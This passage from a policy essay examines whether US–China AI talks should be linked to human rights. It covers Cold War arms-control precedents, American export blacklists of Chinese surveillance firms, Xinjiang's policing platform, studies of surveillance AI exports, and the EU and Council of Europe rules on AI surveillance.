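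In May 1972, Brezhnev and President Richard Nixon agreed to limit missile defences and freeze the number of long-range missile launchers. Each side checked the other's compliance by satellite. Moscow imposed the diploma tax three months later, but neither government withdrew from the agreements over it. In November 1974, Ford and Brezhnev settled the outline of a successor agreement. Moscow rejected the trade deal in January 1975 but kept negotiating about missiles.

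Carter tested the separation harder by openly criticising Soviet repression. In March 1977, a few weeks after he wrote to the dissident Andrei Sakharov, Soviet leaders rejected his first arms proposal. They objected mainly that it went beyond what Ford and Brezhnev had agreed, though the letter probably didn't help. In July 1978, a Moscow court tried Anatoly Shcharansky, a founding member of the Moscow Helsinki Group, and Carter cancelled a computer sale to the Soviet news agency TASS in protest. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still met the Soviet foreign minister that week to negotiate the next arms treaty, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979.

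The Senate never ratified the 1979 treaty. It already faced strong opposition, from Jackson among others, when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and Carter asked the Senate to put it aside. Both governments mostly observed its limits anyway until 1986. In 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on shorter-range missiles over new American missiles in Europe. Both setbacks had military causes. Anger about human rights may have hardened some senators against the treaty, but it did not end any of these negotiations by itself.

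At their December 1987 summit, Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors could visit missile sites and watch the gates of one factory in each country around the clock. Reagan had promised to put human rights, including emigration, high on the summit's agenda, according to JTA's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations*, and thousands of people demonstrated in Washington to press him to keep that promise. He raised human rights at the summit but did not make the treaty depend on them.

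The Soviet Union secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspectors. It had started cheating for military reasons, and would hardly have stopped if the United States had kept quiet about Soviet dissidents.

### What differs with China and AI

The Soviet Union accepted the human-rights provisions because it got something it valued in return. The United States would need to offer China something comparable to get it to sign limits on AI surveillance. It could accept China's claim to sovereignty over Chinese networks, but that would undercut the limits. It could also offer advanced chips, but China might use them for surveillance.

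China has signed no text on AI surveillance with the standing of the Final Act. The closest is a recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's members, including China, adopted in 2021. It opposes using AI for mass surveillance, but it is not binding, and no rival can use it to call a conference like the one in Belgrade and review China's record case by case.

Chinese activists have also tried the Helsinki groups' method. In 2008, more than 300 people signed Charter 08, which was modelled on Charter 77 and appealed to China's constitution and international human-rights texts. A court sentenced Liu Xiaobo, who helped write it, to 11 years in prison, and he died in custody. The Soviet police used informers and wiretaps to break up the monitoring groups. AI makes such organising harder still, because a state with facial recognition and automated monitoring of messages may find a group's members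 before they publish a first report.

Trade gave Washington leverage over Moscow that it lacks with Beijing. American trade with the Soviet Union was worth $220 million in 1971 and $2.5 billion in 1976, according to JTA's *Jackson-Vanik Measure Failed to Put Dent in U.S.-Soviet Trade*, so Congress could withhold benefits at little cost to Americans. Trade with China runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and Beijing can retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. Selvage's explanation depends on governments needing Western economic help, but China is a large lender. Linkage would therefore cost the United States more than it did in 1975 and might well achieve less.

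Finally, governments owned the missiles they agreed to limit, while private companies build most frontier models. An American president who agrees to a limit with Xi must still get the companies to obey it, and as of May 2026 their safety work with Washington was voluntary. Companies also supply much of China's surveillance equipment. Washington can therefore sanction particular suppliers, as it has since 2019, without making talks on AI safety depend on what Beijing does in Xinjiang.

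## The American blacklist of Chinese surveillance companies

In October 2019, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to 20 police organisations in Xinjiang, a region in north-western China, and to eight Chinese technology companies. It cited their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. The US was negotiating a trade deal with China that week, and neither government made the talks depend on the restrictions. Several of the companies lost American customers and investors because of the 2019 restrictions and later measures, but there is little sign that these reduced surveillance in Xinjiang.

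### The policing platform in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which the state-owned military contractor CETC built. It collects data about residents and flags people for officials to investigate. Officials communicate with it through a phone app. For its report *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app and had a Berlin security company reverse engineer it. The researchers could read the app's code and recreate many of its screens, but they had no password and could not see the central system.

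The platform combines data from several kinds of sensors and records:

- cameras, some with facial recognition or night vision
- "wifi sniffers", which record the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers
- checkpoints, and visitor records from housing estates and schools
- electricity use, visits to petrol stations and package deliveries

Officials add more information during home visits, such as a person's blood type and the colour of their car, and link it all to the person's national identity number.

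The app lists 36 types of people for special attention, including those who have returned from abroad, collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm", or seldom use their front door. It also marks 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Much of the system seems to run on simple conditional rules. For example, if the driver of a car is not its registered owner, the app prompts an officer to investigate. Human Rights Watch could not tell how far the central system used anything more advanced. Rules like these can run without the best chips, though they require a large database and many officials.

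According to a leaked police bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang over about a week in June 2017. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reports that officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and formally arrested another 706, together about two-thirds of those flagged. The Irish Times reports that officials put 2,096 under preventive surveillance and were "temporarily unable" to detain 5,508. Some of those flagged had already died, and other people were using their identity cards.

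Human Rights Watch (2020) later analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 people detained in Aksu prefecture after the platform flagged them. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining about 10% of them, but accused nobody in that group of planning or supporting violence. Four in five of the group were listed because of a relative, so only about 2% of all the detainees were accused of downloading or sharing extremist material themselves. In one woman's entry, officials cited four calls from a foreign number, which belonged to her sister.

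The people operating the platform made it even less precise. One official told Human Rights Watch that police had arrest quotas and began detaining drunkards and people who argued with neighbours. Later, tired officials asked leading questions to close cases quickly.

### What newer AI models add

Chinese agencies have since begun to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in censorship and policing. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party’s AI*, studied procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank with Australian government funding. They found that AI now does much of the online censorship and can delete banned posts within seconds. Companies still hire people to interpret satire, coded speech and posts in Uyghur or Tibetan. The advertised jobs typically pay 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month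 and include helping to improve the software that is gradually taking over the reviewers' work.

Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that it had added a DeepSeek model to its "City Brain", which combines data from across the city for local services and the police. Many local police forces made similar announcements. In Shanghai, prosecutors use a model that recommends charges and sentences. A prosecutor who wants a more lenient charge or sentence than the one recommended has to explain why and get approval. The state is also paying for models that can monitor speech in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because the market for these languages is too small to interest companies.

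Some of this evidence shows what agencies ordered or what suppliers advertised, which may be better than what the agencies received. Ryan and colleagues describe the use of generative AI in City Brains as being at an early stage. Still, the move toward generative AI matters for American policy. The 2017 platform produced more leads than officials could properly check, and language models can read files and messages around the clock. Police can also download DeepSeek's models for free, so they don't need an American software supplier.

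### How the Entity List works

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) sets out the procedure and how it applied to Xinjiang:

1. A committee of officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury considers an organisation. It needs reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the organisation acts against American security or foreign policy interests.
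2. A majority vote adds the organisation, but only a unanimous vote can remove it.
3. The Commerce Department publishes the name, and the restriction can take effect the same day.
4. Anyone who wants to send the organisation an item covered by American export rules must apply for a licence. For the 28 organisations listed in 2019, this includes everyday goods that normally need none.
5. Officials review the application. For these 28 they presume that the answer is no, with exceptions for a few items such as protective equipment against chemical agents.

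The rules cover goods from the United States and some foreign goods that contain American parts or depend on American technology. They don't stop Americans from buying a listed company's cameras or shares.

The eight companies were the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the facial recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, the voice recognition company iFlyTek, and two smaller firms, Meiya Pico and Yixin. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, this appears to be the first time the department used the list against companies over human rights.

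The published rule implicates all 28 organisations in the campaign of repression in a single sentence, without separate evidence against each. There is public evidence of a direct link for Hikvision, a CETC subsidiary that won a 2017 contract to supply equipment to the platform. The link to Megvii is weaker. Human Rights Watch first reported that the police app used Megvii's software to check faces, then issued a correction saying the Megvii code in the app did not work. The committee may have had other evidence, but outsiders can't judge it. A listing meant to set a norm would be more persuasive if companies and other governments could see what each firm had done.

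### Later measures, and which still stand

The United States then restricted investment. In June 2021, President Biden widened an existing ban on buying shares in Chinese military companies to cover makers of surveillance technology used for repression. The ban applied to Hikvision from the start, and the Treasury added SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu that December. SenseTime was days away from selling shares in Hong Kong. It postponed the sale, excluded American investors and raised about $740 million before the end of the month.

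Also in December 2021, the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway announced the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative. It addressed a weakness of acting alone, since a buyer refused by an American supplier may find a Japanese or German one. In March 2023 the members published a voluntary code of conduct, which 25 governments including the United States endorsed. They promised to consider human rights when they license exports that buyers could misuse for surveillance, and to share information about risks. The code contains no common list of forbidden buyers and no penalties, and a member that considers human rights and then approves a sale still complies. It is an early form of a norm, and one member can still supply Chinese police whom another has refused.

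The table shows where the main American measures stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Main stated reason | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Licence rule for the companies listed in 2019 | Repression in Xinjiang | In force |
| Ban on investing in listed surveillance firms | Military links and repression | In force |
| Ban on federal purchases of Hikvision and Dahua equipment | National security | In force |
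| Telecom regulator's limits on their cameras and on listed chips | National security | Tightened in October 2026 |
| Extension of the licence rule to subsidiaries | Evasion of the Entity List | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The last row matters because of how Chinese technology groups are organised. SenseTime, for example, told investors in 2021 that the listing applied only to its Beijing subsidiary. In September 2025, the Commerce Department expanded the licence rule to cover companies at least 50% owned by listed organisations. Six weeks later, it suspended the expansion for a year in exchange for a pause in China's new controls on rare earths, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) added two months to the suspension. A supplier that can't sell to a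 listed company may therefore be able to sell to its subsidiary.

Restrictions that protect Americans, by contrast, have tightened. *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecom regulator, barred two devices containing chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. Its chairman called them potential spyware. On 2 December, Security Today's *Hikvision to Withdraw from U.S. Security Camera Marketplace* (2026) reported that Hikvision had confirmed it would stop supplying cameras in the United States, after years of such rules and purchasing bans. These measures reduce the risk that someone in China watches an American street through a Chinese camera, but they don't directly help people filmed by the same company's cameras in Urumqi.

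### What happened to the companies

The listed companies kept growing. The figures below come from their own accounts, in billions of yuan.

| Company | Revenue in 2018 | Revenue in 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | 49.8 | 92.5 | +86% |
| Dahua | 23.7 | 32.2 | +36% |
| iFlyTek | 7.9 | 23.3 | +195% |
| SenseTime | 1.85 | 3.77 | +104% |

Foreign customers also kept buying from Hikvision and Dahua. Hikvision's sales outside China rose from about 14 billion yuan in 2018 to about 26 billion in 2024, not counting its newer product lines. Dahua earned a little over a third of its revenue abroad in 2018 and about half in 2024. In October 2026, *Hikvision Fortifies IoT Security Protocols as Western Sanctions Pressure Global Surveillance Giant* (2026) still described Hikvision as the world's largest supplier of video surveillance equipment.

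The measures may have hurt the companies even though sales kept growing, since sales might have grown faster without them. Hikvision's revenue rose by about 38% a year from 2012 to 2018 and by 11% a year from 2018 to 2024. The measures may not explain this slowdown, because growth had already fallen to 19% in 2018, before the listing, and Chinese local governments later ran short of money for cameras. Profit gives a better hint of harm, as Hikvision's rose only from 11.4 billion yuan in 2018 to 12.0 billion in 2024, while its sales almost doubled. Its annual spending on research rose by more than 7 billion yuan over the same period, and some of the increase probably paid for redesigning products around non-American parts.

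Stockpiling also gave Hikvision time to adapt. Its inventory roughly doubled in 2019, from 5.7 to 11.3 billion yuan. Chinese substitutes for camera components were readily available, since HiSilicon advertises chips "designed for the surveillance market" that can detect faces. Later American controls on HiSilicon made those chips scarcer for a time, which suggests that limits on chipmaking hurt camera makers more than losing American components did. Other equipment, such as machines for reading DNA, is harder to replace. The American company Thermo Fisher had supplied these machines to Xinjiang police, but said in February 2019, before the listing, that it would stop selling them there.

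The younger AI companies suffered more because they needed investors. Megvii applied to list its shares in Hong Kong in August 2019, let the application lapse after the Entity List decision, then applied in Shanghai and withdrew in 2024. SenseTime's revenue from city-management systems roughly halved in 2022, and by 2024 generative AI accounted for more than 60% of its revenue. Sanctions may have encouraged that change, though the pandemic and shrinking city budgets can explain much of it.

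### What happened in Xinjiang

In December 2019, two months after the listing, Xinjiang's governor announced that everyone in the camps had "graduated". Researchers and journalists later found that some camps had closed and others had become ordinary detention centres. The authorities also relied more on formal prison sentences. Official figures that Human Rights Watch compiled in 2022 show more than 540,000 prosecutions in the region since 2017.

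The listing is an unlikely cause of the camp closures. It restricted American equipment, which the camps did not need to keep people detained. Beijing also faced pressure that autumn from leaked documents about the camps and from a bill in Congress to sanction officials. If foreign pressure contributed to the closures, exposure of the camps probably had more effect than the export rule.

The rule also did not stop the platform from spreading. The United States had restricted exports to parts of CETC in August 2018 on national security grounds. In January 2020, according to Human Rights Watch, a procurement document showed that CETC had built a similar platform in Yinchuan, a city in a region with many Hui Muslims, for 281 million yuan (nearly $43 million). How police there use it is unclear. By October 2024, five years after iFlyTek was blacklisted, 89 courts and other judicial bodies were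 using its language model.

The rule does at least keep American exporters from openly supplying these police forces. A government may think that worth doing even if the police buy the same goods elsewhere. This result is easier to defend, though weaker than the rule's supporters hoped for.

### Unrest, purchases and innovation

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, helps explain why outside pressure has achieved so little. It examines whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government control unrest and whether the government's purchases then help the companies that make the technology.

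The economists combined 9,267 reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local governments bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area. Richer or fast-changing cities might have both more protests and more cameras, so the economists used the weather, which affects whether people come out to protest but not, by itself, what the police buy. The result held in this analysis too.

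They used the weather again to test whether the purchases reduced unrest. On days when the weather favoured protest, places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition had less unrest than places that had not. This evidence is indirect, since nobody assigned the cameras at random, and governments that buy cameras may also hire more police. Reports of unrest may be missing where censorship is strongest.

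Finally, they compared companies before and after their first government contracts. In the two years after winning one, a facial recognition company produced about 49% more new software. It wrote more for both commercial customers and the state, and became more likely to export. In related work, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman argue that part of the benefit comes from access to government data, such as street camera footage, which a company can use to train products for other customers.

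Much of the demand for surveillance comes from local officials who fear unrest, and export controls don't change that fear. Sanctions may even tie the companies more closely to the police, if they lose foreign investors and replace them with state money. But working for the police is profitable partly because of commercial and foreign customers, whom outsiders can influence. Closing rich markets to a company because of its police contracts would make such contracts less attractive. The study's data end in 2019, so they can't show whether companies respond to this kind of pressure. Hikvision's case is discouraging, since it lost the American market and kept its police customers.

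### Beijing's answer

The Chinese government presents its policy in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism. ICIJ reports that when the bulletins leaked, China's embassy in London called them "pure fabrication", described the camps as vocational training centres and said there had been no terrorist incident in three years. Riots in Urumqi did kill nearly 200 people in 2009, most of them Han Chinese, and later attacks killed dozens more. That history could justify watching people suspected of planning violence, but not detaining a woman because her sister phoned from abroad. The Aksu list suggests that cases like hers were far more common than cases of suspected violence.

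Beijing also says that Xinjiang is an internal affair, much as Moscow answered complaints about dissidents in the 1970s. This is a weak reply to an export rule, because the United States is free to decide what Americans sell to China's police even if China is free to run them as it likes.

Beijing's third answer is that Washington uses human rights and security as a cover for holding back Chinese competitors. The 2019 list gives some support to both sides. Twenty of the 28 organisations were police bodies, which don't compete with American companies, but the other eight included several of China's most promising AI firms. The decision about subsidiaries helps Beijing's case more, because if a rule meant to stop evasion of human rights sanctions can be traded for rare earths, Chinese officials can reasonably conclude that it was a bargaining chip. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable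 entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes experts who urge Washington to stop using new restrictions as leverage.

China has also begun to retaliate with trade restrictions of its own. After Washington added companies to its list of firms linked to the Chinese military in 2026, Beijing banned exports of goods with military uses to ten American organisations, including two rare-earth companies, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). Future human-rights listings may therefore harm American companies more than the 2019 listings did.

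### Whether talks on AI buy silence

Some critics of engagement fear that a government which wants an AI agreement will protect the talks by no longer criticising abuses. If they are right, we would expect the United States to have said less, listed fewer companies or relaxed its measures around the time of the meetings on AI.

The United States kept criticising and penalising China over human rights in 2024 while the two governments discussed AI. At the AI talks in Geneva in May, the American delegation raised China's misuse of the technology. Two days later, the United States barred imports from 26 more Chinese textile companies over forced labour in Xinjiang. Biden raised human rights with Xi in Lima that November, at the meeting where they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Less than four weeks later, the Commerce Department put Uniview, another large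 Chinese camera maker, on the Entity List for enabling surveillance of Uyghurs.

There is much better evidence that negotiations on other subjects have led the United States to hold back over abuses in Xinjiang. In June 2020, Trump told Axios that he had held off on sanctioning Chinese officials over Xinjiang because "we were in the middle of a major trade deal". In November 2023, the Biden administration removed a police forensic institute from the Entity List, where it had been since 2020 over abuses in Xinjiang, to get China's help against fentanyl. At the summit where they reached this deal, Biden and Xi also agreed to hold AI talks, but the concession was for action on drugs.

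In 2026, Washington has softened what it says about Chinese surveillance, though the new AI dialogue probably didn't cause the change. State surveillance, which the Americans apparently raised in Geneva, is not among the dialogue's published topics. The newest restrictions on Chinese technology cite threats to the United States rather than the treatment of Uyghurs. But Ryan and colleagues note that Trump dropped civil-rights protections from American AI policy in 2025, the year before the two presidents agreed to the dialogue. The suspension of the rule on subsidiaries also came before that agreement, in exchange for Chinese concessions on rare earths.

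Negotiators' choice of words could also mute criticism, in a less obvious way. The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025) objects that the usual definition of AI safety leaves out abuse by governments. China's official safety requirements include preventing models from producing content that "incites subversion". If the two governments jointly praise progress on "AI safety", each can mean something different, and Beijing can count its censorship as part of that progress. As with cooperation on "misuse", they can avoid this by naming specific dangers.

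Negotiating AI alongside tariffs and rare earths is the larger risk, because past administrations have traded human-rights measures in such talks. Congress could make such trades harder by requiring the government to explain itself publicly, with evidence about the company's conduct in Xinjiang, before removing a company listed on human-rights grounds. The suspension of the rule on subsidiaries ends on 10 January 2027, and American negotiators will again have to decide what, if anything, to ask for in return for extending it.

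## Surveillance exports and the rules democracies offer instead

China's surveillance companies, including some on the American blacklist, sell to police forces around the world. Export controls give Washington little power over these sales, because the buyers get their cameras and software from China. Democratic governments have also tried to set rules for how police and other agencies use such systems. In 2023 and 2024 they agreed on three sets of rules that China did not help write: voluntary principles, an EU law that bans some uses, and a treaty on AI and human rights.

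### Who sells and who buys

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, counted international sales of surveillance AI, such as facial recognition and "smart city" systems, between 2008 and 2021. The four economists, who also studied unrest and facial recognition inside China, started with 1,300 sources from an earlier report, then searched company websites and news reports, including those of firms in a financial database. Software identified the seller, the buyer and the year, and a person checked each deal. They found 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China was the exporter in 250 of them and the United States in 215.

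The economists compared these deals with trade in other advanced products, such as robots and genomic equipment, to see whether China exports a lot of surveillance AI in particular or just a lot of everything. China stood out far more in surveillance AI than in any other advanced technology.

They then divided the 100 largest economies by how democratic they are. The table shows how many deals the average country in each group made as a buyer.

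| Seller | Average for 48 mature democracies | Average for 52 weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Any country | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI overall, partly because they are richer, but only about 9% of their deals were with China, compared with about 26% for less democratic countries. After adjusting for income and distance, and comparing with China's other advanced exports, the economists estimate that a less democratic government makes a country about 22 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China. American sales don't show this pattern. Chinese aid doesn't explain it, since countries that received more aid were no more likely to buy.

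Weak democracies and autocracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. A large rise in unrest (one standard deviation) raised the chance of a Chinese deal that year by 7 to 10 percentage points. Purchases did not rise beforehand, which suggests that the unrest came first. But the estimates are only about twice their standard errors, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on who buys. Mature democracies did not buy more from China in years of unrest.

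The evidence that these imports keep autocrats in power is weaker still. Of the 21 undemocratic countries that bought relatively many Chinese systems during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought few. If the purchases made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear by chance about 11% of the time. Beraja and colleagues also find that elections became less fair in countries that bought Chinese systems during unrest, but they don't claim that the systems caused this. Elections also became less fair, though less consistently, in undemocratic countries that bought American systems. The most likely explanation is that governments that are becoming more repressive buy surveillance equipment from whoever will sell it, along with other tools of control.

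The data have other limits. The economists counted only deals that companies or the press had announced, and secret sales may follow a different pattern. American firms may keep quiet about customers who would embarrass them, though the main results hold without American sales. A German security system for a bridge counts the same as a Chinese surveillance system for a whole city. The data end in 2021, before police could add language models to the systems they had bought.

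### Serbia's cameras

Serbia shows how such a sale works and how local law can limit it. In 2014 a driver killed a pedestrian in Belgrade and fled to China, where police used a photograph to find him within days. Huawei later used the case in its marketing. In 2017 Serbia's interior ministry signed a partnership with the company, and in 2019 officials announced 1,000 cameras with facial recognition at 800 places in Belgrade. The ministry treated the contract documents as confidential.

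Besides the cameras, the relationship included joint patrols by Chinese and Serbian police in Belgrade, which began in 2019. *Dark Path* (2026), a study of Chinese projects in El Salvador, describes a similar package of police advisers, AI-powered equipment and training, and asserts that its purpose is to watch dissidents and control the population. Serbia's reasons look more mixed. Catching a fugitive driver is ordinary police work, but the same cameras can identify everyone at a protest.

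Serbia wants to join the EU and had copied much of the EU's data protection law into its own. Serbia's law required the ministry to assess the risks to people's rights before it used the Chinese camera system. In November 2019 the data protection commissioner rejected the assessment as inadequate. The ministry then twice proposed laws to authorise biometric surveillance, but withdrew them in 2021 and 2022 after public campaigns. The ministry said in those years that it wasn't using the cameras to recognise faces, but outsiders couldn't check. The rules Serbia copied from the EU gave critics a legal way to delay the most intrusive use of the Chinese equipment, although they didn't stop Serbia from buying it.

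Serbian police also misused tools from a supplier in a democracy. In December 2024 Amnesty International reported that they had used products from Cellebrite, an Israeli company, to unlock journalists' and activists' phones, and had then installed spyware on some of the phones. Norway had paid for the Cellebrite tools as part of a programme to help Serbia qualify for EU membership. Cellebrite cut off some of its Serbian customers two months after the report.

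### Suppliers in democracies

Sellers outside China made about three quarters of the deals in the less democratic group, according to the table's averages. Germany made 124 smart-city deals worldwide, second only to China's 158. Only 3 of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had announced any ban on such exports. The bans do not explain why American sales lean towards democracies, because they leaned further that way before the first ban in 2018.

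Western companies have also supplied China itself. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises a New York Times investigation into Nvidia and Intel chips in Chinese surveillance computers. The computers' manufacturer openly mentioned surveillance in its marketing. Nvidia and Intel had promoted the project as a success for their chips, but later said they had not known it might violate Uyghurs' rights. Amnesty reported in 2020 that French, Swedish and Dutch companies had sold facial recognition, cameras or emotion-reading software to Chinese police, security projects or universities.

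### The EU's bans

The EU's AI Act has prohibited several kinds of surveillance since 2 February 2025:

- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security cameras
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
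- using biometric data to infer someone's race, religion, political opinions, union membership or sexual orientation
- identifying people live and at a distance in public places for police purposes

The last ban has three exceptions. Police may look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may act to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a foreseeable terrorist attack. They may also search for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, according to the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

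Even then, a country must first pass its own law to permit live identification. Police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and get approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

The rules also limit prediction, but according to WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024), police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. The policing platform in Xinjiang would fail this test in most cases researchers have seen, because it flagged people for things like seldom using their front door.

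The EU's AI Act exempts systems that governments use only for national security, defence or military purposes. China justifies its surveillance platform in Xinjiang on similar grounds. An EU government that wanted to build a platform like it would still be subject to its own courts and the European Convention on Human Rights, but it could argue that the Act did not apply.

The Act also does little about exports. The ban on live identification covers police use but not sale, according to WilmerHale. The other bans cover sales within the EU, so a company can still make a forbidden system in Europe and sell it elsewhere. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to extend the bans to such sales, but the final law left this out. Separate EU export rules let governments require a licence for covert surveillance tools that might be used for internal repression, but these rules mostly don't cover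 ordinary street cameras.

The bans survived the first major revision of the Act, in 2026. The revision kept the law's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* reports that the revision also delayed some compliance requirements and added new restrictions. A ban on AI tools that create sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Commission's original proposal for the revision focused on postponing the duties for "high-risk" systems. These include software that searches recorded footage for a face, which the Act regulates but does not ban. Those duties matter a great deal because police can learn almost as much about a protest from yesterday's video as from a live feed.

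Companies that break the bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide revenue. Each country decides whether to fine its own public authorities, which are the main users of police surveillance.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI and human rights. Governments that join must ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. They must assess risks, keep enough records for people to challenge a decision, and provide an effective remedy. They must also consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium, but the convention itself bans no specific use. Each government can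 choose its own legal methods, which makes the treaty an example of interoperability.

The duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. A government can either apply the treaty's rules to other private companies or address the risks in another way. It need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, though these must still comply with international human rights law. The treaty does not cover national defence.

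The first signatories of the Council of Europe's AI treaty included the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU, Irish Tech News reported. Albania's signature on 15 June 2026 brought the total to 21, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Signatories aren't bound until they ratify the treaty, which the EU did on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The treaty takes effect about three months after it has five ratifications, including three from the Council's member states. It apparently doesn't have enough yet. Because the EU joined on behalf of its members, those three will probably have to come from non-EU countries such as Britain, Norway or Ukraine.

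Once the treaty is in force, governments will report to one another on what they have done. It sets up no inspector, court or penalties. A country that did not help negotiate the treaty can join only if every existing party agrees, so a single party could keep China out.

### The guiding principles of 2023

The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet, addressed surveillance more directly in its *Guiding Principles on Government Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023). The principles cover internet controls that suppress rights, AI-assisted cameras that persistently track people without a proper legal basis, and data analysis that helps governments target critics or minorities. Under the principles, governments should have a clear legal basis for surveillance, avoid discrimination, collect no more data than they need, and give people a way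 to complain. They should also test systems for bias and train the officials who use them. The coalition encourages governments to keep logs so that a court or regulator can later see who searched for whom.

The Freedom Online Coalition's 36 members agreed on the guiding principles, and 44 countries endorsed them, according to Nextgov's *Guiding Principles on Spyware Emphasize Human Rights, Accountability* (2023). In October 2023 the American ambassador delivered a related statement to the UN Human Rights Council on behalf of 59 countries, according to the Coalition's *Joint Statement Presented at the 54th Session* (2023). This is a respectable start for a norm, but the principles are voluntary and loosely worded. A government can create its own legal basis for tracking people, and the principles don't appoint anyone to judge whether that basis is proper.

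In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the Coalition and 65 other international bodies. The United States had chaired the Coalition when its members wrote the principles.

### Writing rules without the rivals

Supporters of rules among like-minded states argue that such rules can be stricter if authoritarian governments don't help write them. Beijing would be unlikely to accept a ban on sorting people by religion, and might want any text on "misuse" to cover dissent. A bloc of like-minded states can also act sooner. Its market gives it some influence over outsiders, because a company that wants to sell in Europe may build one product to European rules and sell it everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. Countries that hope to join the EU have a further reason to copy its laws, as Serbia did.

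Beraja and colleagues suggest that governments could regulate trade in surveillance technology, as they already do with weapons technology and goods made with child labour. Surveillance exports can harm people in the importing country who had no say in the purchase, and the software may have been improved with data that police collected for repression. The economists warn that such regulations work only if governments can credibly commit to enforcing them.

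Critics reply that buyers outside the bloc choose on price and availability. A mayor with a crime problem wants cameras, a loan and someone to install the system. The principles and the treaty provide none of these. A country that turns China down still has to find another supplier.

There is little evidence on whether price draws buyers to China. The median Chinese contract was worth $22.5 million and the median contract from elsewhere $21.5 million, but Beraja and colleagues know the value of only about 5% of the deals and don't know how many cameras each contract bought. There is better evidence that availability matters, since countries without their own investment in AI bought more from China. But price and availability can't explain why undemocratic governments favour China for surveillance AI and not for other advanced products. Some of them probably want technology that a government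 like theirs has already tested on protests.

This suggests different policies for different buyers. A government that wants to suppress protest will ignore European principles, and a cheaper German camera would only help it. China's deals, however, are split almost evenly between mature democracies and other countries. In the democracies, courts, regulators and opposition parties can hold police to rules on how they operate a system, whoever made it. Kenya, for instance, belongs to the Freedom Online Coalition, and its police use a Huawei camera network in Nairobi. Advising Kenya on audits and court oversight might protect more people than trying to replace the cameras.

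Norway's experience in Serbia shows that a subsidised Western alternative makes sense only with conditions on its use. Donors could pay for the regulator as well as the equipment, and suspend software updates if police target journalists. That would cost more than issuing a declaration, and nobody has yet offered it on a scale comparable to China's exports.

### The credibility objection

Beijing and many buyers can answer that democracies do much of what they condemn. British police scan crowds with live facial recognition, and in August 2025 the government announced ten more vans carrying the cameras. The EU's AI Act doesn't restrict the British police because Britain is outside the EU.

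In March 2025 the parliament of Hungary, an EU member, allowed the government to ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Critics said this broke the EU's AI Act. Part of the legal dispute was whether comparing still images with a database counts as "real-time" identification. More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June anyway, and police said they would not fine the marchers.

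The US State Department began using AI in March 2025 to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas, so that it could cancel their visas, according to press reports. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the government's wider campaign against foreign students and academics over pro-Palestinian speech violated the Constitution.

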